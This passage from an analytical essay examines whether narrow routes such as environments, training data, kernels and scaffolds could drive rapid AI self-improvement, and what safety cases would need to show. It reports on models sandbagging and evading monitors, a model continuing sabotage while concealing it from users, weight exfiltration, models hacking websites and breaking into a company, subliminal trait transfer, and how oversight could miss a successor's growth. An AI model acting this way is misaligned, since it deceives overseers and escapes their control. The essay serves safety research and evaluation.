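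This exchange somewhat supports the linking premise, because even someone who expects an explosion attributes most of that explosion to general research ability. But superhuman programming is close to what narrow routes require, and a threefold speed-up would exceed the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning.

Diminishing returns could also end the loop, even without organisational friction. Researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The outcome depends on whether automated research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate the return to research, where a value above 1 means that progress accelerates. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with returns like these, progress would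 become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That calculation assumes that AI has already automated all research and nothing else becomes a bottleneck, so it is weak evidence about narrow routes on their own. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval also extends below 1. The estimates cover years when compute was growing rapidly, so they may attribute to software some gains that needed more chips. But they could also be too low, because most leave out post-training and scaffolds, where several of the narrow routes have their largest measured effects.

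### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher at a leading company could see no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

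Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can easily produce many of both. People at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but their employers have a financial interest in rapid progress.

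Another company researcher believed in a "bootstrapping level", a minimum capability that a model needs before it can improve without people. In a simplified version, the model must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers. Human time would then stop being a major constraint. Others thought escaping the limits of current methods would take fundamental breakthroughs.

If there is such a level, a feedback path could stay weak through several generations of models and then strengthen quickly, so the average effect of past models would be a poor predictor of the next model's effect. The experiments on self-judging models suggest that evaluating one's own answers involves several abilities, which a model can have to different degrees. Different routes could therefore reach the level at different times, starting with those that have the best verifiers.

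The interviews show how some well-placed people reason about these limits, but not how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, the sample was not random, and a single author developed the categories for the answers. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 experiments on self-improvement, including AIDE² and the agents that ran whole post-training jobs.

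## Whether a misaligned model could steer these routes

A misaligned model could influence AI progress in two situations. In a developer-run loop, a company has the model write data, environments or code for the next model, and the model uses that work to serve its own goals. In unauthorised improvement, the model makes itself more capable without permission, perhaps after copying its weights to an outside server. Unauthorised improvement is closer to the popular picture of a runaway AI, but a developer-run loop requires much less of the model because the company supplies almost everything it needs.

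### What each situation requires

The table gives rough estimates of what a model would need to follow each route without permission, inferred from experiments in which people granted the access.

| Route | Access to weights | Computing power | Scorer | Time | What a developer-run loop already provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | None | Enough to run the model | Test tasks | Hours to weeks | Tasks, and software that keeps the best version |
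| Kernels and training code | None to write the code | A suitable chip, then a training run that uses the code | Timer and correctness tests | Days to write, longer to benefit | Chips, tests and training runs |
| Distillation | The student's | Enough to run the teacher and train the student | The teacher's outputs | Hours for a small student, longer for a large one | Teacher, student and chips |
| Training data | Those of the model to be trained | Many attempts, then fine-tuning | A verifier | Hours for a small model, longer for a large one | Problems, verifier and fine-tuning |
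| Training environments | Those of the model to be trained | Thousands of rollouts, with training | Checks in each environment | Days or more | Chips and reinforcement learning software |
| Reward functions | Those of the model to be trained | A training run for each candidate | A trusted final test | Days to weeks | Training runs and the final test |

Scaffold changes require the least access. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 30 points for about $22,000 without changing the model's weights. An agent that can edit its own control code and run tests may already have everything it needs to make such changes.

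Training the weights needs the most. Take a model with 397 billion weights, the size of the largest Qwen simulator, and H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model takes about 2 bytes per weight. Ordinary training of all the weights takes about 16, because the training program also stores information about how to change each one:

- running the model: 397 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 0.79 terabytes, or 10 chips
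- training all its weights: 397 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.35 terabytes, or 80 chips

These are minimums, since both also need memory for the text being processed. Training a small set of additional weights takes much less memory than training all of a model's weights, but the model would still need a copy of its weights and control of the chips.

Anthropic considered both situations in its February 2026 Risk Report, in a section on sabotage separate from its claims about automated research. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 would probably fail visibly if it tried to copy its weights to an outside server. If the copy did get out, it might run out of money or break down. Inside the company, staff might notice unexplained use of chips because chips are valuable, though Anthropic counted this as only a weak safeguard.

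These judgements may not hold for stronger models. Mowshowitz, commenting on the August report, was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping. He also saw no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2, the company's unreleased internal system, would do little harm.

### Influence through a successor's training data

The developer-run loop already exists. By February, Opus 4.6 was generating data at Anthropic and working on model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. Anthropic said people still took part in and reviewed every critical part of its research, but it expected this to change.

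Anthropic assessed the danger that the model could influence a successor's goals through the training data it writes. It rated this and other dangers by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the task would be. It rated influence through training data as moderate on both measures, and stealing weights, running a hidden copy inside the company and planting security flaws as highly complex.

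It named three mitigating factors:

- Lack of propensity, which it rated strong. Its tests had found essentially no sign of motives that would lead Opus 4.6 to make a successor both misaligned and deceptive. The task would also take far more data than one conversation can produce, so a single lapse would not normally be enough.
- Data review, rated moderate. Automatic filters check much of the training data, though not all of it, and staff regularly look at samples. Anthropic expected to catch most blatant attempts, but did not think this ruled out the risk.
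- Later audits, rated weak. Any influence would have to survive future tests of the successor, which Anthropic expected to be better than today's. They might include tools for comparing two models' internal workings and for tracing behaviour back to training data.

The only strong factor concerns the model's goals. Clymer and colleagues would call this an argument from trustworthiness, so evidence that the model cannot automate research adds little to it. It does help if the model lacks the subtlety that sabotage would require, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 struggled with some forms of it. But a developer has to test for this separately.

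The automatic scores that make a route narrow also limit some kinds of interference. A model that deliberately writes slow kernels will fail the timing test, and Anthropic notes that reinforcement learning on coding and machine-learning tasks discourages deliberately poor work on anything checkable. However, a verifier that confirms a bug fix works does not test what else a student model will learn from training on it. A misaligned model could therefore influence a successor more through training data and reward functions than through kernels, because data and rewards shape the successor's behaviour directly.

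In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Much of the company's case relies on staff noticing if a model misbehaves. Mowshowitz objected that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The failure was in a test setup, and the data filters may work better, but it weakens the inference that sabotage hasn't occurred because none has been detected.

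A model could also make its successor misaligned by accident. Mowshowitz relays a point from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, that a model without bad goals might do this through sloppy work. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's August definition of misalignment leaves out an important danger by excluding honest mistakes. His example is OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He describes most of the harm in that case as incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process.

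### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model may be able to influence another through training data that seem unrelated to the traits it passes on. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on the numbers alone, a student model was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

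A filter that reads such data would find nothing about cats, so the result weakens the case for data review as a safeguard. Model-written data could also pass on an unwanted trait without the developer or the teacher model intending it.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals, fine-tuning students on 10,000 number sequences at a time. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a block of weights with d rows and k columns, it trains:

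r × (d + k) weights

Here r is the rank, which the developer chooses. For a block with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 weights, which is 0.4% of the number in the block.

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves, the share rose to 50.4% at a rank of 32 but only 10.3% at a rank of 512. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced no such effect.

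The student also had to see similar instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the standard opening instruction reduced the share of answers mentioning wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. Some traits did not transfer at all, and a Llama model showed no effect. Nief and colleagues also describe work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

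Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour, which is probably right for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The newer experiments therefore can't show whether LoRA explains those results too.

A model that trains on its own successful attempts always shares a base model with its teacher. A successor that is pretrained separately usually does not, so the finding applies more to repeated rounds of post-training than to a new generation of models. Ordinary training may also weaken subtle influences. Anthropic expects subtly harmful data to have trouble influencing a model when mixed with any significant quantity of normal data, although it calls its understanding of the subject "somewhat immature".

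### Whether a model would want a better successor

The usual argument for expecting unauthorised improvement is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that the same reasoning should make an AI cautious, because a more capable system with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, just as it would threaten people. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, without assuming that AI has feelings.

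An AI could try to avoid the danger by giving its successor the same objective. Salib thinks this would often fail, because training can instil a goal that only correlates with the intended one. In an experiment he cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. It learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests.

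Suppose an AI rewarded for making paper clips comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see this as a waste of metal. Copying the reward function does not pass on the first AI's goal, because neither system's goal is written there. The goals are spread across billions of weights that nobody, including the AI, knows how to interpret.

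Salib also expects AI to recognise the danger of a rival before it can improve itself, because recognising the danger takes some understanding of its own goals, while self-improvement also takes advanced machine-learning skills. He expects it to solve alignment last. In that case, AIs at roughly human level would hold back until they knew how to preserve their goals, and progress would pause if it were up to them. He thinks they could also cooperate to prevent an arms race, for instance by showing one another their code.

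The argument about timing depends on the premise that self-improvement takes cutting-edge research, which narrow routes do not require. The order he predicted may have held anyway, since he found that GPT-4 could already explain the risk. But a model that can explain a danger won't necessarily act on it. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code because that was their task.

Critics have also replied that people use medicines, training and tools to improve themselves without much fear of losing their values. They argue that an AI could make small changes, test each one and return to a backup if something went wrong. It might also accept some risk if it expected people to shut it down or a rival to overtake it. Salib has answered that a changed system might prefer its new goals and refuse to return to the backup.

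In a developer-run loop, the model does not decide whether to build a successor. Salib recognises that people might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger, but his argument does not cover it. Nor does it show that a more self-aware model would be safe to use this way. Salib suggests that AIs might interfere with human research to prevent stronger systems, partly because developers would stop running the old ones. A model that could not prevent its successor would have a similar reason to try to pass on its own goals. On his premises the attempt would often fail, because the model has not solved alignment either, but a failed attempt could still leave the successor misaligned.

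### Changes that leave the weights alone

Salib's argument is strongest when training changes an AI's weights, because training can change its goals too. He considers two ways an AI might avoid this risk. It could make exact copies of itself, but a copy whose goal is to maximise its own output would compete with the original. It could also run on faster hardware, which he calls a relatively limited and low-risk improvement, although a system that thinks much faster may develop different priorities. In a reply to critics of an earlier version of the paper, he accepted that some improvements carry less risk of misalignment, but thought they were less likely to transform an AI's capabilities.

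A model has much less reason for caution when changing its scaffold than when training a successor. Its weights stay the same, along with any goals they contain, and it can test a new tool before adopting it and restore the old file afterwards. Some risk remains because new prompts or memories can change how the same weights behave. Writing a faster kernel is even safer for the model because its outputs barely change. But the kernel makes a more capable successor possible only when someone uses it in training, and then the model again faces the risk that the successor may not share its goals.

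The model's caution is therefore weakest for scaffolds, which also require the least access. Scaffold searches tend to stall and their results vary widely between tasks, which limits the gains and provides some protection. For this route, a developer would do better to restrict which files an agent can edit than to rely on its reluctance to change itself.

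## What an inability argument would have to show

To cover narrow routes, a developer has to replace the linking premise, that only a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid growth. A version without the gap would be:

*During the deployment window, the model could not drive rapid growth in its own or its successors' capability by any route or combination of routes, given the people, chips and software it would have to work with.*

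"Rapid" needs a numerical definition, such as twice the normal pace, as in Anthropic's outcome threshold. The last part of the premise matters because developers supply most of what a narrow route requires. A model that can't decide which environments are worth writing may still write useful ones from an engineer's list.

A developer could try to show that the model lacks the skill for any of the routes, or that all the routes together would add too little. It could also try to show that the model couldn't control the loop, but this supports a weaker conclusion, because capability might still grow rapidly in a direction the model hadn't chosen.

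### Testing for each skill

If a model lacked every relevant skill, its developer wouldn't need to know how much each route could add. By late 2026, developers of leading models can no longer claim that, because GPT-4 could write useful rewards for simulated robots in 2023 and GPT-5 has written environments that improved smaller models. A developer would instead have to argue that its model isn't good enough at any of these tasks to matter, so the tests have to measure how well the model does them.

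OpenAI's RSI Index is intended to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7%, according to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July launch page. The table also includes Terra, a cheaper model released with Sol, and the four individual tests for which the page gives scores.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
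| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs that took OpenAI researchers hours or days | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small model in five hours | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | Combined score | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

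Sol's 57.9% on the index is not the plain average of its four scores, which is about 47%. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to self-improvement, points out that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula for combining them. The 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate or a measure of how close Sol is to improving itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page for a stronger model, gives no score on the index.

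The individual tests are easier to interpret. In the NanoGPT test, the score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

Sol's score of 9.69% means training ran about 1.11 times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training ran about 3.6 times as fast. On Anthropic's training-code task, Claude Mythos Preview did far better than a skilled person. The tests involve different models and starting code, but a developer that reported only one could make this skill look either weak or superhuman, depending on which it chose.

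PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent full marks if its model matches the official post-trained version, and no extra credit if its model is better. The test can therefore show that an agent is catching up with human developers, but not that it has overtaken them, which would matter most for a successor. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that its agents often settle on a narrow set of strategies and can't yet reliably carry out a full post-training recipe. Even so, according to The Decoder, Sol needed only a fairly loose prompt to post-train a smaller model.

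OpenAI's tests cover kernels, training code and post-training reasonably well. They cover training data only as one part of a post-training job, and they have no separate score for writing scaffolds, reward functions or environments. The debugging test comes closest to covering environments, since some of its tasks require the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or bad environments from real experiments, but finding a faulty environment is a different skill from writing a good one.

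This is a serious omission, because many rollouts and later models can reuse one good environment. Experiments such as Eureka and EvoEnv have measured how well models write rewards and environments, so a developer could turn them into a regular test. The model would write environments for a field, a training program would train a student in them, and hidden tests would measure how much the student improved. A second student, trained in environments written by people, would provide a comparison:

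score = (gain from the model's environments) ÷ (gain from human-written environments)

At $2 per chip-hour, training a student for a day on eight chips costs $384, so 50 such runs would cost about $19,000. A leading company could easily afford this for every new model.

Failure on any of these tests is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol, and mostly tested evasion by asking Astra to do it. But an inability argument should hold whatever the model's motives, so a developer can't rely on good alignment to show that the model was trying.

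Cheating creates the opposite problem. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. Without the attempts in which Sol cheated, METR's estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. So even the ordinary claim about research ability depended partly on a measure of overall progress.

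### Adding up the gains

A developer can accept that its model has these skills and still argue that their combined effect is small. In the example from Anthropic's policy, narrow routes would have to multiply effective computing power by nine in a year, on top of normal progress, to double the pace. The table gives invented estimates of what each route might contribute.

| Route | Best estimate | Upper limit |
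|---|---|---|
| Kernels and training code | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Training data | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Environments and rewards | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Scaffolds | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| All together (multiplied) | 5.0 | 25.5 |

The premise holds at the best estimates but not at the upper limits. Multiplying the upper limits may exaggerate the total, since training data and environments could teach a model the same things. The routes would also be unlikely to all reach their upper limits at once if the errors in the estimates were independent, but they may not be. If results from small models understate what a leading model could gain, as the results from Absolute Zero suggest, every estimate based on small models is too low.

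The main weakness of the approach in late 2026 is that most published experiments measure one route at a time, in small models, and report benchmark scores that are hard to convert into computing power. The companies that could run the same experiments on leading models publish little about them.

The estimates also need to cover more than one generation. Gains that look small in a single round might still meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if each successor is better at producing the next gain. A developer would have to give the successor the environment-writing test too and compare the results. If the successor's environments are no better for students than its predecessor's, that route is probably not compounding.

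### Measuring outcomes

Developers can also check such estimates against the progress they actually make. In Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March paper, the researchers proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside organisations to track:

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; detection of deliberate sabotage; tests for misalignment; compute efficiency |
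| Surveys | Staff views on AI and productivity; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; use of computing power; share of spending that goes on computing power; actions that AI may take with or without approval |

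Most of these measure how much research AI does or how well people oversee it. Compute efficiency measures progress most directly, and it can reflect a gain from any route. It is the yearly percentage reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the reduction is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. If they become nine times as efficient, it is 89%. Because a very large acceleration can look like a modest change in the percentage, companies should report the multiple as well.

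Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this metric doesn't identify the cause of a gain. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all contribute, and some algorithms become more valuable as models grow. They cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best performance anyone can reach. To estimate efficiency accurately, a company may have to train extra models that it will never use.

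Another outcome measure is how many points the best models gain on a capability index in a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Ninefold growth in effective computing power is about 3.2 doublings, so it would add about 14 points in a year. Twice the normal pace would add about 28.

Like compute efficiency, the index can reflect a gain from any route, but only after someone has trained and tested the better model. It takes several models to establish a change in slope. Outsiders may have to wait longer, because they can't test a system that a company keeps to itself.

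Anthropic's own index measures how much of its AI research Claude leads, and the company rated this at 26% in August 2026. Suppose this share reflects the time people would have spent on the work. If Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. That limit applies only to the speed of existing research work. Without leading any research, a model could write thousands of environments at people's request, and its successor could still be much more capable.

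The use of computing power can provide an earlier sign. OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months, although OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. To detect narrow routes, a company would also need to count the computing power used to write code separately from the computing power used to write training data and environments.

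### Showing that the model cannot control the loop

The remaining approach is to argue that people decide what the loop improves and what goes into the next model. A developer would need to list which outputs enter training without review, which files and chips the model can reach, and who can stop a run. It would also need to test its oversight by instructing a model to sabotage research and counting how often the monitors catch it, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

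Some of this evidence exists. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the institute found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. When the institute placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of attempts. In 76% of those cases, Sol mentioned the sabotage in its private reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

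Monitors with access to Sol's reasoning worked much better than those with access only to its actions. This makes the argument weaker for Astra, whose reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools, and staff can stop a task if something looks wrong.

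Watching the model work may not be enough, because a flawed environment causes harm only later, when a successor trains in it. Suppose the model writes a scorer that gives slightly more credit to answers that sound confident. Nothing suspicious happens while it writes the scorer, and the successor becomes overconfident only after thousands of rollouts. The proposed metric on defects would help if companies applied it to training data and environments, but the paper's examples are code changes, data analyses and records of training runs. Samples of training data and environments should be added.

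This kind of argument also depends on restrictions that people maintain, so in Clymer and colleagues' terms it is mostly an argument from control. Capability could still grow too fast for anyone's safeguards even if the model has no influence over the direction of that growth, and the argument doesn't address this danger.

### A model that writes poor papers and good environments

Suppose a company has a model, A, that fails a test of open-ended research. Reviewers reject its papers, much as they rejected those by Claude Opus 4.8. But A writes excellent training environments, and the company uses them to train B. B gains 14 index points in six months, when the normal gain is 7. B then writes the environments for C, with the same result.

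| Month | What happens | What would notice | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company tests A | A test that trains students in A's environments | Tests of open-ended research, kernels and debugging |
| 1–2 | A writes 20,000 environments | Records of what A wrote; engineers spending less time on environments | Total spending on computing power |
| 3–5 | The company trains B | Small training runs with and without A's environments; early versions of B | Public capability indices |
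| 6 | The company finishes B | A capability index, though B could be an outlier | The long-term slope |
| 12 | The company finishes C | The slope of the index; compute efficiency | Tests of open-ended research, if C still writes poor papers |

Each Agent World Model environment cost about 57 cents, so writing 20,000 of them would cost about $11,400, which is far too little to stand out in a large company's spending. The rollouts would use much more computing power, but they would look like ordinary reinforcement learning.

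The company could therefore know about the gain at the start if it ran the right test, or by about the third month if it compared small training runs. It would have a commercial reason to compare them, to learn which environments were worth using. Outsiders might see a jump after six months, but the company could reasonably attribute it to something else, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Outsiders might have good evidence of a trend only after a year, when the company would already have completed two rounds of the loop.

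An open-ended research test might never detect this, because A really is weak at open-ended research. It would be a mistake to infer from A's poor papers that B will improve at the normal pace.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before frontier training runs. This timing would help with narrow routes, because a case made only before release comes after the successor exists. The developer would also have to forecast what the run will produce instead of waiting for a capability index to change.

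OpenAI had taken a similar approach in August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Smaller runs could provide much of the evidence on narrow routes too. A developer could list the data, rewards and environments that earlier models had written for the planned run, train small models with and without them, and predict the gain. If early versions of the new model exceeded the prediction by more than an agreed margin, the developer would stop the run.

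One objection is that nobody could establish the rewritten premise. A red team can't list every route, let alone every combination, and an agent might invent a new one. If the standard is impossible to meet, developers may ignore it, or treat every model as dangerous and learn nothing from the exercise.

The objection would succeed if a safety case had to be a proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) ask only for an argument that the system is safe enough where it operates. In sketches of safety cases on its alignment research site, Anthropic accepted that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible and asked for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A developer can reserve part of that limit for unknown routes, as an engineer allows for unidentified faults.

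A developer also doesn't have to find every route separately. Most routes to a successor go through a training run, which needs chips and takes time, so a limit on growth between approved runs would cover routes that no red team had listed. Scaffold changes are the main exception because they can take effect without training. The developer could retest the model after each major scaffold change and restrict which files the model can edit.

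This answers the claim that the premise is impossible to support, but supporting it would still be difficult. If the acceptable risk is 0.1%, the developer needs good reason to think that unknown routes contribute less than that, and a few dozen small experiments can't provide it. Wide margins might be enough for a weak model, but the upper limits for a leading model in late 2026 are too uncertain, so the developer would have to rely on control and trustworthiness for much of its case.
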